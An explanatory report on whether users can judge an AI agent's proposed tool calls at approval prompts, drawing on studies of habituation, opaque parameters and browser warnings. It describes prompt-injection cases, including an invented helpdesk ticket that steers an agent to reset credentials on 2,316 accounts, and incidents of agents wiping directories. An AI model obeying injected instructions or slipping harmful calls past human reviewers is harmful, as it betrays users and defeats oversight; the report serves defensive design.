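# Whether users can judge the consequences of an AI agent's proposed action, and how to present them

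## What a user is asked to decide when an agent wants to act

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by calling software tools, not only by writing text. Agents search inboxes, edit files, run commands, change settings in company systems and make purchases. Many stop before a risky step and ask the user to allow or refuse it. This protects the user only if they can tell what the step will do. That is easy when an agent asks whether to buy a train ticket at a stated price, but much harder when the request consists of codes and filters, or when an attacker has steered the agent into making it.

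### From a request to a tool call

An agent is built around a language model, a program that on its own can only continue a piece of text. To let the model act, a surrounding program sends it the user's request and a list of tools, then carries out the tool calls the model writes. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, each tool has a unique name, usually a description in plain language, and a schema of the inputs it expects. The standard describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model chooses which tool to use based on the context and the user's words.

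A tool call is a request from an agent to a program. It consists of an operation and its parameters, the values that specify what the operation acts on and how. In a call that sends an email, sending is the operation, and the recipient, the text and the attachment are parameters. The program runs the call and returns the result as text to the agent's model, which then writes another call or stops.

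When a user types "move Thursday's meeting to Friday", the agent might list the week's calendar entries, find the identifier of the right one, and issue an update with that identifier and a new time. Any details in the update that the user didn't specify come from what the agent read along the way or from a guess.

### Where the approval prompt interrupts

An approval prompt is a message that lets a user allow or refuse an action after the model proposes it and before a program executes it. *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function*, an AWS guide for developers who build agents on Amazon Bedrock, describes the process. The developer marks certain actions as needing confirmation. When the agent decides on one of them, Bedrock holds it back and sends the application the function, its details and an identifier for the call. The function runs only if the user chooses CONFIRM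 rather than DENY.

By the time the user is asked to approve or reject a tool call, the agent has already done the reading and made the choices that led to it, and the prompt usually shows none of this.

Vendors expect a lot from the user who must approve an agent's action. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a human always be able to deny a call and that applications display a tool's inputs before sending them, but it leaves the screen design to each application. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, a documentation page for people who connect their own tools to ChatGPT, advises users to review carefully the input to any action that writes data, because a wrong input can "destroy, alter, or share data". That input is JSON, a format of names and values that programs exchange. ChatGPT asks for confirmation of write actions by default, but it relies on a label to identify them and exempts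 any tool labeled read-only. The tool's own provider supplies the label, so a dishonest provider could keep its tool from ever triggering a prompt. Under the Model Context Protocol, applications should distrust such labels unless they trust the provider.

Approval prompts are common in production agents. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 systems as of April 2026, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Devin and Manus, and found run-time approval in 15 of them. Slightly more, 16, set limits in advance on what the agent may access, such as permitted folders or network addresses, and no other mechanism was as common as these two. The counts come from public documentation, engineering blogs and incident reports, so they could miss undisclosed mechanisms. Researchers have paid approval much less attention than product teams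 have. Of the 59 academic papers Wang and colleagues collected, five proposed an approval mechanism.

In most of the 15 systems, the user decides on one command or call at a time. Devin's users decide on a whole plan, and later on the finished code. Codex runs actions freely inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where they can do little damage, and users decide only when an action would cross its boundary. The systems differ even more in what they show the user. By default, Manus and ChatGPT Actions request permission with almost no context, which Wang and colleagues judge leaves users "essentially guessing". Claude Code shows the raw text of a command, which a programmer can often read but most other people cannot. For a file edit, it shows the changes in full. Users therefore get the least information in the prompts they see most often, those for single commands, and the most when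 deciding on file edits and plans.

The survey describes the spring of 2026, and practice has changed since. In March, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code still asked by default about every file write and shell command. In August, Anthropic made an automatic reviewer the default for Claude Code on its individual and team plans. This reviewer is a model that judges each proposed action in place of the user. Anthropic then extended the change to most Claude apps on those plans, according to an October update to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business runs on.

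### How an attacker's action reaches the prompt

An agent reads many things its user did not write, including web pages, emails, shared documents and the results of its own tool calls. Prompt injection is text planted in such material that makes the agent follow an attacker's instructions. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) compares it to phishing, with the AI as the victim. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to deal with the night's emails, and one sent by an attacker leads the agent to look for bank statements and share them.

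*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the typed text to the database separately, so that the database never executes the text. Nobody can do the same for a language model, because it receives instructions and data as a single run of text and only predicts what comes next. David C concludes that developers may never fully remove the problem, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an outsider can get it to use privileges the outsider doesn't have. Designers should plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

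Most indirect prompt injection attempts fail. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI, in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. About 3 percent (8,648) succeeded, including at least one against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

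Not all later models have improved on this. In July 2026 the testing firm Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each on newer models. With approval checks switched off, the attacks succeeded 0.09 percent of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models and 19 percent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two sets of attacks are too different for their rates to be compared directly, but current models vary widely. Even a low rate offers limited reassurance where anyone can submit material for the agent to read, because an attacker can try again.

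When a prompt injection succeeds, the harm usually requires a tool call, which the user can reject at an approval prompt. AWS recommends confirmation for this purpose, and OpenAI tells users to check that an action looks right and that any information it shares is appropriate for the context. But the injected call comes from the same agent and in the same format as legitimate calls, so it looks like the agent's own next step.

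### A constructed example: ticket 4417

This example and its figures are invented. An administrator at a firm with 2,400 user accounts asks an agent to clear the helpdesk tickets. The agent can read the ticket queue and call the identity system, the software that holds the firm's accounts and controls who may log in. An attacker has planted text in ticket 4417. After reading it, the agent proposes a single call to the identity system that would reset the passwords and replace the recovery addresses on 2,316 accounts, including 14 administrator accounts.

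A credential is anything that proves identity to a system, such as a password, key, token or recovery address. The system sends password reset links to the recovery address, though it may look like just a contact detail. If an agent changes that address, whoever reads mail at the new one can request a link and take over the account, even after its owner has chosen another password.

The administrator sees none of this spelled out in the approval prompt, which reads "Update users to resolve ticket 4417" and displays a filter and an encoded value.

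Each ingredient has a counterpart in real products. Okta, which sells identity software, offers an early-access server that lets administrators manage their organisation's accounts through an AI agent. One of its tools, manage_user, can create, update, list, deactivate and delete users. It also handles authentication factors, which people use to prove who they are, according to Okta's *User management* page. Okta's announcement of the server advertised bulk user updates from a single plain-language prompt.

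Encoded values are also normal in calls to identity systems. Google's *REST Resource* page for user accounts recommends sending a password as a hexadecimal-encoded hash, a string of digits and letters computed from the password, so that the password itself is not sent. The administrator therefore cannot treat an unreadable value in such a call as a warning on its own, because it may reflect good practice.

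The example's route through a helpdesk also has a precedent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks* describes a demonstration by the security firm Cato Networks in which an outsider's support ticket carried instructions that an AI tool then executed with an employee's privileges. The example simplifies by making the whole change in one call, whereas a real agent might need several.

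### Five judgements

To answer the prompt well, the administrator has to judge five things: the operation, its targets, its extent, whether anyone asked for it, and whether anyone can undo it. The first four expand on *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), which argues that a reviewer must know what the user allowed, what exactly is about to happen, and how earlier steps connect the two. Conventional prompts, it argues, show only part of what is about to happen and neither of the other two. Reversibility is on the list because it determines how much harm a wrong answer does. Anthropic graded the harm in real coding sessions on a scale from 0, for a fully reversible change in the user's own workspace, to 10, for irreversible damage across a company.

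| To judge | What the prompt for ticket 4417 displays | What the call would do |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | "Update users" | Reset passwords and replace recovery addresses |
| Targets | A filter | Change employees' accounts, including those of 14 administrators |
| Extent | No figure | Change 2,316 of 2,400 accounts |
| Whether anyone asked for it | "to resolve ticket 4417" | Carry out an attacker's instruction |
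| Whether anyone can undo it | Nothing | Cause harm that is only partly reversible |

Users can seldom tell from an operation's name what it will do. "Update" can mean correcting a misspelt surname or changing where password reset links are sent. In Okta's tool, one name covers both deactivating an account, which an administrator can reverse, and permanently deleting it. The administrator needs to know which fields the call would write to, and with what values.

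Targets and extent are easy to confuse, and a user can judge one correctly and the other wrongly. Resetting the password on one employee's account is routine helpdesk work, but resetting 2,316 at once stops work across the firm. A small extent doesn't make the action safe either if the one account belongs to an administrator. A filter makes both harder to judge because it gives only a condition, and the identity system determines which accounts meet it.

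A person seems indispensable for judging whether anyone asked for the action. Wang and colleagues argue that the request leaves out some of the information needed to judge this, such as a limit the user never stated, and that no model can supply missing information, however capable it becomes. But the administrator in the example did ask the agent to "clear the tickets". Tickets often call for password resets, so that instruction can be mistaken for permission to do whatever a ticket requests. Wang and colleagues use the term mis-authorization for this kind of failure, in which a user's own instruction opens the way to an injected one. The administrator knows that nobody meant to change credentials across the whole firm, but that knowledge helps only if the administrator can see that the call would do so.

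The call can be only partly undone. Passwords can be reset again, but the old recovery addresses can be restored only if someone kept a copy. If an intruder has already read some of the mail, that can't be reversed. The 14 administrators whose accounts the call would change are also among the people best placed to repair the damage.

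## Whether users read the prompt

The administrator in the example can catch the change to 2,316 accounts only by reading the prompt. By the time it appears, the agent may already have asked about dozens of other tickets, nearly all of them harmless and rightly approved. Researchers have studied how such repeated prompts affect attention for about two decades, first with browser warnings and consent dialogs and more recently with agents.

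### How repetition lowers attention

Habituation means paying less attention to a message after seeing it repeatedly. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, explain it with the theory that the brain forms a model of a thing when a person first sees it, then compares each later instance with that model. If the two match, the brain responds less and the person relies on the model, so a user sees the usual box without taking in what this one contains. The comparison is automatic and unconscious, so intending to be careful may not help much.

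People habituate to warnings quickly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at warnings and found that visual processing dropped steeply at the second exposure. Vance and colleagues repeated the experiment over a five-day working week and found that attention recovered somewhat overnight, but not enough to offset the overall decline.

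When prompts are consistently harmless, users also learn that pressing "allow" lets the work continue with no bad consequences, while pressing "deny" delays it, usually for no benefit. After a few dozen prompts, they have good reason to expect that the next one will be harmless too. This inference from experience differs from habituation, which dulls attention even to messages that often deserve it.

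A field experiment by Vance and colleagues partly separates the two. For three working weeks, 102 students downloaded and ranked three apps a day on their own phones, using an app store that the researchers had built but presented as someone else's. Before each download, a screen listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested permission to do one of four things, such as delete their photos or charge their credit card. They had also quizzed the students on the list and warned them that they could lose course credit for too many lapses.

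At the start, the students rejected 87 percent of the forbidden apps. By the end, those whose permission screen always looked the same rejected 55 percent, while those whose screen changed its appearance each time, sometimes with an animation, still rejected 76 percent.

Rarity can't explain this decline, because more than a third of the screens (2,695 of 7,248) listed a forbidden permission. Both groups faced the same risks, so the 21-point gap between them must come from the changing appearance, which slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Some of the remaining decline may have been ordinary learning, since students who installed a forbidden app saw no harm come of it. The task was easier than judging a tool call, because the students only had to spot one of four phrases they already knew.

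A developer working with a coding agent may face dozens or hundreds of approval decisions a day, according to Anthropic, and many developers look for a way to avoid them. In a study of 16 people described in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to make prompts go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. In 80 of them the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt had contained too little information. David Gomes and Travis McPeak, announcing an automatic reviewer for their coding tool Cursor, write that after enough repeated prompts "people stop reading carefully".

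### A dangerous command among routine ones

Surveys and incident reports can't measure how often users would catch a harmful proposal, so researchers have to plant one. Anthropic published such an experiment in August 2026. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran whether or not the tester approved.

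The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 harmful commands, or 13.6 percent, so their unsafe approval rate (the share of harmful proposals that users approve) was 86.4 percent. They did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17 percent of the commands that came early and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent, and its rate stayed flat regardless of session length.

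Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. The other cells in the table were calculated by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A rule that stopped any command the tester or the reviewer objected to would have stopped 943, or 89.6 percent. The reviewer was the only one to object to 800 of these, and the tester was the only one to object to 6.

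The testers were also weakest on the commands the reviewer missed, where a second check would have been most useful. They refused only 5.2 percent of these, compared with 14.6 percent of the commands the reviewer blocked. If their refusals had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 it missed. Perhaps those commands looked less alarming. No tester saw the reviewer's verdict, so the table doesn't show how a person and a reviewer would work together.

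The testers probably did worse than people guarding their own systems would, because they had no code or data of their own at stake and had a job to finish. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, describe two older studies that suggest how large this effect can be. In one, from 2007, 53 percent of 57 participants clicked through a browser warning on a banking site, but only 36 percent did so in the group using their own passwords. In the other, more than 40 percent of participants said that being in a laboratory had influenced them to click through. Effects of that size would raise the 13.6 percent considerably, but are unlikely to raise it to 89. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and serious unrequested harm was more common under manual approval there too.

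Each session had only one planted command, so the fall from 17 to 5 percent compares different testers rather than tracking the same people as they tired. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to make the swap. If testers who clicked quickly had answered more prompts by then, part of the fall reflects differences between testers. With one planted command per session, the test also can't show whether catching an attack makes a user more watchful.

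A larger gap is the lack of results for harmless commands, since a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. A proper comparison between people and a reviewer also needs the legitimate approval rate, which is the share of harmless proposals each approves. Another reason to want that figure is that Anthropic sells the reviewer and published these results to explain why it was making the reviewer the default.

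The design made the testers' job easier than the administrator's because the planted command was clearly dangerous as written. A tester who read it and knew the basics of a command line knew enough to refuse. The prompt for ticket 4417 displays a filter and an encoded value, and an administrator could read every character without learning what the action would do.

Some testers who approved the command may have read it and trusted the test environment to contain the damage. But earlier experiments with ordinary dialog boxes suggest that many people don't notice such a swap. Vance and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed paid online workers the same dialog in quick succession and then changed its contents. Only 14 percent noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed immediately to a third.

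### Approving 97 percent of prompts and rejecting 39 percent of plans

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts in ordinary use, but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval. It takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click through prompts by reflex, and the plan rejections as a sign that users examine some requests more closely than others.

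The 97 percent approval rate proves little by itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one prompt in a thousand is harmful, and that two users each refuse 3 percent of the harmless ones because the agent picked the wrong file or because they changed their minds. One user also refuses every harmful prompt, while the other approves 86.4 percent of them, as Anthropic's testers did. The careful user's overall approval rate is 96.90 percent and the careless user's is 96.99 percent. Harmless prompts are so much more common that they almost entirely determine the overall rate, and no amount of usage data of this kind would tell the two users apart.

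The 97 percent rate covers only the prompts that users are still shown, so it also leaves out decisions they have made in bulk. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. As of June 2026, about half of the people who used it from the command line had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt.

Some of these users watch the agent's work instead of reading each prompt. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* summarises an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users automatically approved more actions than new users did, but also interrupted the agent more often (in roughly 9 percent of turns, against 5 percent for new users). The newsletter considers this a deliberate change of strategy, from checking each step to watching the whole. The Decoder is more sceptical in *AI agents are thriving in software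 development but barely exist anywhere else*, noting that the experienced users don't step in much more often. Watching works tolerably well when an agent is taking a wrong approach in a codebase. It wouldn't help the administrator, because a single call replaces all the recovery addresses, leaving no chance to interrupt.

Habit may explain why people push back so much more on plans than on single commands, since plans come up less often. The decline within Anthropic's test sessions fits this explanation. But testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue built up during the session can explain only a small part of what they missed. They may have brought the habit with them from years of seeing other dialogs. Vance and colleagues found that a night's rest only partly restores attention, which makes this plausible, though Anthropic's experiment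 can't confirm it.

The rarity of harmful prompts explains the usage figures better. If few commands deserve a refusal, users will refuse few. Users may reject a safe plan because it tackles the problem in a way they dislike or does more than they wanted, and objecting before the work starts takes only a sentence. Anthropic doesn't define what counts as rejecting a plan. If asking for a revision counts, then much of the 39 percent is ordinary editing and isn't evidence of vigilance against danger. Rarity doesn't excuse the harmful commands that testers missed in the experiment, because every tester received one, but it can explain why they had stopped looking.

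Plans are probably also easier to judge, because agents write them in ordinary language and users can compare them with what they had in mind. Wang and colleagues found that plans also carry more information than the raw commands in most prompts. People who review one kind of material carefully can still be lax with another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, found that 61 percent of respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote for them often approved at least one type of action without close review.

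In that survey, 62 percent of respondents were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands, but greater concern didn't consistently go with more careful approval. Developers in safety-critical work reported approving without close review more often than others did, for six of the seven types of action. These are self-reports, but they are evidence against the idea that the problem is a careless minority who need reminding of the risks. *Let the Agent Do It* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that users may repeatedly approve actions out of habit, fatigue or the need to keep working, so repeated approval doesn't necessarily mean that they have come to trust the agent.

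Plans and single prompts differ in how often they appear, what they contain and the consequences of refusing them, so we can't tell from Anthropic's two percentages how much each factor matters. We could find out with an experiment that shows users the same harmful action inside a plan and as a raw command, equally often. Until then, the safest interpretation is that the 97 percent mostly reflects how rarely users should refuse, and that habit and difficulty matter mainly in those rare cases.

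### What happened with consent dialogs and browser warnings

*Trained to accept* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) tested twelve versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite requests and button labels that stressed the user's free choice made people less likely to consent. The more a version looked like a software licence agreement, the more people accepted it blindly. Böhme and Köpsell attribute this to years of licence agreements, which people must accept to continue, and which had trained users to press the button whenever a dialog looked like one. If they are right, users can accept a new prompt blindly the first time they see it, out of a habit they learned from other software.

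Browser warnings had an equally poor reputation, which rested mostly on small laboratory studies. Of the eleven earlier studies that Vance and colleagues tabulate, seven didn't observe habituation directly but inferred it from other behaviour, such as people ignoring a warning. Akhawe and Felt used statistics that Firefox and Chrome collect from consenting users to count how people responded to 25.4 million real warnings in the spring and early summer of 2013. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through to reach the page.

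| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware (the site may infect the computer) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (the site may be an impostor) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL (the browser cannot verify a secure connection) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In five of the six cases, most users heeded the warning. The exception was an SSL warning. Malware and phishing warnings were almost always correct, while SSL warnings often appeared only because a site's owner had misconfigured the server. People clicked through most often where false alarms were common, as one would expect if they had learned from experience which warnings to believe.

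How often a warning appeared also seems to have mattered among Chrome's SSL warnings. The most common error, a security certificate from an unrecognised issuer, made up 56 percent of these warnings, and users clicked through 82 percent of them. Expired certificates made up 18 percent, and users clicked through 57 percent of those. Users got past half of the unrecognised-issuer warnings within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue, but they also suggest that an expired certificate may surprise people because the site used to work.

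Chrome's 70 percent click-through rate is partly a result of repeated warnings. Firefox remembered a user's decision about a site, whereas Chrome asked again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine someone who turns back from one faulty site but proceeds to another nine times. Firefox would record two warnings and a click-through rate of 50 percent, while Chrome would record ten warnings and a rate of 90 percent. An agent that asks for approval every time it runs a routine command inflates its approval rate in the same way, and each needless repeat may further habituate the user to the prompt.

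Making warnings harder to dismiss deterred fewer users than designers had hoped. Firefox required three clicks to get past an SSL warning, and 84 percent of users who made the first two also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suspect that users decide once and then click through the remaining steps. Users opened Chrome's "Help me understand" link at only 1.6 percent of SSL warnings, which suggests that few would open a link to see the parameters in an approval prompt.

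*Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes how Google then redesigned the Chrome warning. Google replaced technical terms such as "certificate" with plain words, made the safe choice a bright blue button, and moved the option to proceed behind a link marked "Advanced". In a field experiment on early versions of the browser, the share of warnings that users obeyed rose from 30.9 to 58.3 percent. The new text in the old layout reached only 32.1 percent, so almost all of the gain came from the layout. After the general release in August 2014, the share rose from 37 to 62 percent, and it was still 61 percent months later. An effect due only to novelty would have worn off by then, although most users saw at most one such warning a month and so had little chance to get used to it.

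The designers wanted people to understand the warning, but they did not achieve this. When they asked survey respondents to choose between two possible consequences of ignoring it, 49.2 percent chose correctly with the new text and 37.7 percent with the old, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Google could use the blue button to push everyone towards one answer because leaving the page was nearly always the safe choice and seldom caused much inconvenience. But most of what an agent proposes is what the user wants. An approval prompt that steered people towards "deny" would obstruct the work at almost every step, and users would soon switch it off. Such a design makes sense only for the few actions that another check has already flagged as risky.

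Habituation may not be the main problem when warnings are rare and usually right. Reeder and colleagues surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users at the moment they encountered a real warning, in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings in the Field* (2018). According to Google Research's abstract of the study, users had many reasons for obeying or ignoring warnings, the reasons depended on the situation, and no single failure such as habituation dominated. The remaining problems were smaller misunderstandings about what a particular warning meant in a particular context.

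## Whether users can decode the parameters

Even an administrator who read every character of the prompt for ticket 4417 couldn't tell from its filter and encoded value that the call would change who can get into 2,316 accounts. They would have to look something up.

A parameter is opaque when a user can't tell its effect from what the prompt displays. To find out, the user may have to convert a string, query a database, open a file or know how a particular tool behaves. The table lists six kinds of opacity and what each one hides in the example.

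| Kind of opacity | Where the missing information is | What it hides in the call for ticket 4417 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded value | In the value, once someone decodes it | The new passwords and recovery addresses |
| Internal identifier | In a database record | Nothing, because the call selects accounts by filter |
| Filter or wildcard | In the data that the condition matches | The number of accounts, and the 14 administrators among them |
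| Script name | In a file of commands | Nothing |
| Truncated text | In the part that the screen leaves out | Nothing |
| Tool name | In the tool's documentation or code | That "update" includes changing credentials |

Many users probably won't look beyond the prompt. According to *Let the Agent Do It*, people often understand agents mainly through what they can see, so the prompt's text is nearly all the evidence these users have.

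### Encoded values

Programs often rewrite data in a limited set of characters so that other systems don't garble its accents, punctuation or line breaks. Base64, a common scheme, uses 64 letters, digits and symbols. It turns "Friday" into `RnJpZGF5` and "Monday" into `TW9uZGF5`. If an agent asks to move a meeting to `RnJpZGF5`, the request is harmless, but the user doesn't know which day they are agreeing to.

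Anyone can decode Base64 in seconds with a free tool because it needs no key. But the user first has to recognise it and copy the string into a decoder. If the string contains a password, pasting it into a website itself leaks the password.

Hashes are harder, because nobody can practically recover the original password from a good hash, so no display could show the administrator the password behind the kind of hash that Google recommends for its user accounts. But the administrator only needs the name of the field that the value goes into. Decoding the value in ticket 4417 would reveal two such names, password and recovery address, and either should be enough to make an administrator stop.

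No published experiment appears to have tested how often users approve harmful calls with encoded parameters. The dangerous commands in Anthropic's test were readable without decoding. Hossain and colleagues showed some participants the exact parameters, and those participants approved fewer unsafe actions than people shown only a short description. However, the scenarios concerned email and calendars, cloud documents and procurement, and the paper mentions no encoded values. In a third experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) described each action to participants in words.

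The closest evidence comes from cryptocurrency wallets, programs that hold a person's keys and ask them to "sign" (approve) requests from websites. These requests often appear as long hexadecimal strings or lists of technical fields. Qin and Duan (2026), in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, gave six simulated requests to 128 people who had used such wallets. Half saw a copy of the ordinary screen of MetaMask, a popular wallet. Of this group, 36.5 percent signed a request that would let someone else spend an unlimited amount of one of their currencies, and 32.7 percent signed a phishing request.

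Only 61.5 percent of the same people signed an ordinary login, and 57.7 percent a routine purchase of a digital collectible, so the screen also failed to help many of them recognize harmless requests. They were no less confident when the request was dangerous. On a five-point scale, they rated their confidence at 4.00 and 3.90 for the two dangerous requests and at 3.88 for each of the two harmless ones. A user who can't decode a request may not notice that they can't, and so may have no reason to stop and ask for help.

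Some of those who signed may have understood the risk. In an earlier test by Qin and Duan, 30 participants rated an unlimited spending permission as much riskier than a limited one (4.33 versus 2.93 out of 5) but signed it almost as often (40 versus 43 percent). Still, the difficulty of reading the requests seems to explain part of the failure, because fewer people signed either dangerous request when the researchers translated it into plain language.

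Both dangerous requests used a standard format that names each field, which helps users more than a bare encoded string would. On the other hand, participants had no real money at stake. The paper's text also attaches the two main figures to the wrong tasks, and the percentages fit a group of 52 people, not the reported 64. The study is good evidence that experienced users misjudge technical requests, but weaker evidence of how often they do so.

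### Internal identifiers

An internal identifier is the label a program uses for one of its own records. For example, an agent might ask to move event `4mt8q2` to Friday. Decoding the label doesn't help, because it has no meaning outside the calendar's database. Either the user has to look up the record, or the application has to look it up and display the event's title.

Users also struggle to check an identifier when they already know what it should be. Before sending money, some banks text the customer the amount, the destination account and a code to type in to confirm the transfer. If malicious software on the customer's computer has changed the destination, the text shows the altered account number, and a customer who spots it can stop the payment. *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008) tested whether customers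 would notice such a change.

Three of the four researchers, Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, restated the results in a follow-up paper, *Display Security for Online Transactions* (2010). The attacks succeeded 21 percent of the time when half the digits of the account number had changed, and 61 percent of the time when only one digit in eight had. They conclude that people are fundamentally limited in how reliably they can verify long strings, and that banks should not assume a customer meant every payment confirmed with a code. They propose having the phone compare the numbers.

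About four in five attacks failed when the change was large, so people can often check a string if they have something to check it against. Bank customers know which account they mean to pay, but a user who approves a tool call has usually never seen the identifier, because the agent found it while working. To that user, a completely wrong identifier looks as plausible as the right one.

People also tend to check some fields and skip others. In Qin and Duan's survey of 50 wallet users, 78 percent said they looked at the amount in a request and 71 percent at the recipient's address, while few examined the more technical fields. The prompt for ticket 4417 contains neither an amount nor a recipient. If the call had listed its targets by identifier instead of using a filter, the administrator couldn't have told whose accounts they were, but a list of 2,316 entries would at least have looked alarmingly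 long.

### Filters and wildcards

A wildcard is a symbol that stands for any text, so the command `rm *.tmp` deletes every file in the current folder whose name ends in ".tmp". These files are usually no longer needed, and a beginner can learn to read the command in a minute. But the command doesn't show whether it will delete three files or three thousand. That depends on what is in the folder when it runs, so the number can change after the user has read the prompt.

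Suppose the filter in ticket 4417 selects all accounts whose status is "active". An administrator who knows the firm could work out that this means nearly everyone, but a prompt about one ticket gives them little reason to try. Even if they did, they wouldn't learn that 14 of the accounts belong to administrators.

Symbols in command lines can be easy to misread. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes an agent that tried to delete a file named with a single tilde (~). On a command line, an unquoted tilde stands for the user's home directory, so the command deleted that instead. In another incident, malformed quotation marks caused a command to wipe an entire drive. A user who knew what the agent was supposed to delete could easily have read either command as deleting only that.

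Researchers don't seem to have measured how well people can tell, from the filter shown in an approval prompt, how many records a call would change. A study could easily test this by asking participants for that number before they approve or reject the call.

### Script names

Software projects often keep a file of named shortcuts, each of which stands for one or more commands. In a JavaScript project, `npm run build` runs whatever commands are listed under "build", which normally turn the source code into a finished program. A developer may type it twenty times a day, and it looks the same after someone has replaced those commands. `python3 setup.py`, an example from the study of file incidents, also looks routine, but approving it authorises any code in the script.

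The largest body of evidence on how people judge agents' commands comes from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. A log of the agent's recent activity appears above each prompt. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed more than 40,000 runs of the game, comprising 409,000 decisions, and found that players missed about a third of the threats on average.

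| Kind of threat | Example | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly destructive command | Deleting everything on the disk | 11.7% |
| Lasting change to the machine | Planting a scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running outside code | Installing a package whose name imitates a well-known one | 33.4% |
| Reading files beyond the task | Opening the file of cloud credentials | 35.0% |

The command to open the cloud credentials shows the file's name, "credentials", so hard-to-read parameters can't explain the last row. Players still missed threats of this kind about three times as often as plainly destructive ones. Some were presumably in a hurry. Others may not have known that letting an agent read such a file is dangerous, since the agent can then pass on the contents.

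Script names made threats even harder to spot. Players missed the game's three threats hidden behind an `npm run` command 52.5 percent of the time, compared with 28.4 percent for the other attacks that sent data out or ran outside code. They missed one of the three, `npm run analyze`, 64.7 percent of the time, the highest rate among all 37 threats in the game.

The log displayed the script, so players could have read what that command did. The script ran a tool that analyses the project's code, then sent the output to an outside server. Wauters infers that players don't read the log closely, but some may have read it and seen no harm, since the script sent out a report on the code and no passwords. The game's results can't distinguish between these explanations. The game also didn't present the same attack with and without a script name, so differences between the attacks may account for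 some of the 24-point gap.

Displaying the script would help only if it were the version about to run. A commenter quoted by Wauters points out that an agent might already have edited the shortcuts file, or the code a shortcut calls, without needing approval. The user would still see the same familiar name.

Players also blocked many harmless commands. Forty-five percent blocked `rm -rf dist/`, which starts with the same letters as the command that deletes everything on a disk but only clears a folder of build output that the next build recreates. Forty-three percent refused to let the agent stop a program occupying a network port, and 59 percent blocked a command that pointed the project at the company's own package server. Together with the script names, these results suggest that many players judged commands by how they looked, blocking those that resembled a known danger and approving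 those that resembled daily work.

Some players who caught every threat also blocked many safe commands. The player caught every threat in 35.2 percent of cases, but did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands in only 20.8 percent. In seven percent of cases, the player approved every command.

A command's text is sometimes not enough to tell whether the command is harmful. Players split almost evenly over a command that displays `.zshrc`, a file of command-line settings, with 45.9 percent approving it. Approval is harmless unless the developer stores secrets in that file, such as access keys, which the command would reveal. Real users would know whether their own file contained secrets, if they remembered, but players could only guess.

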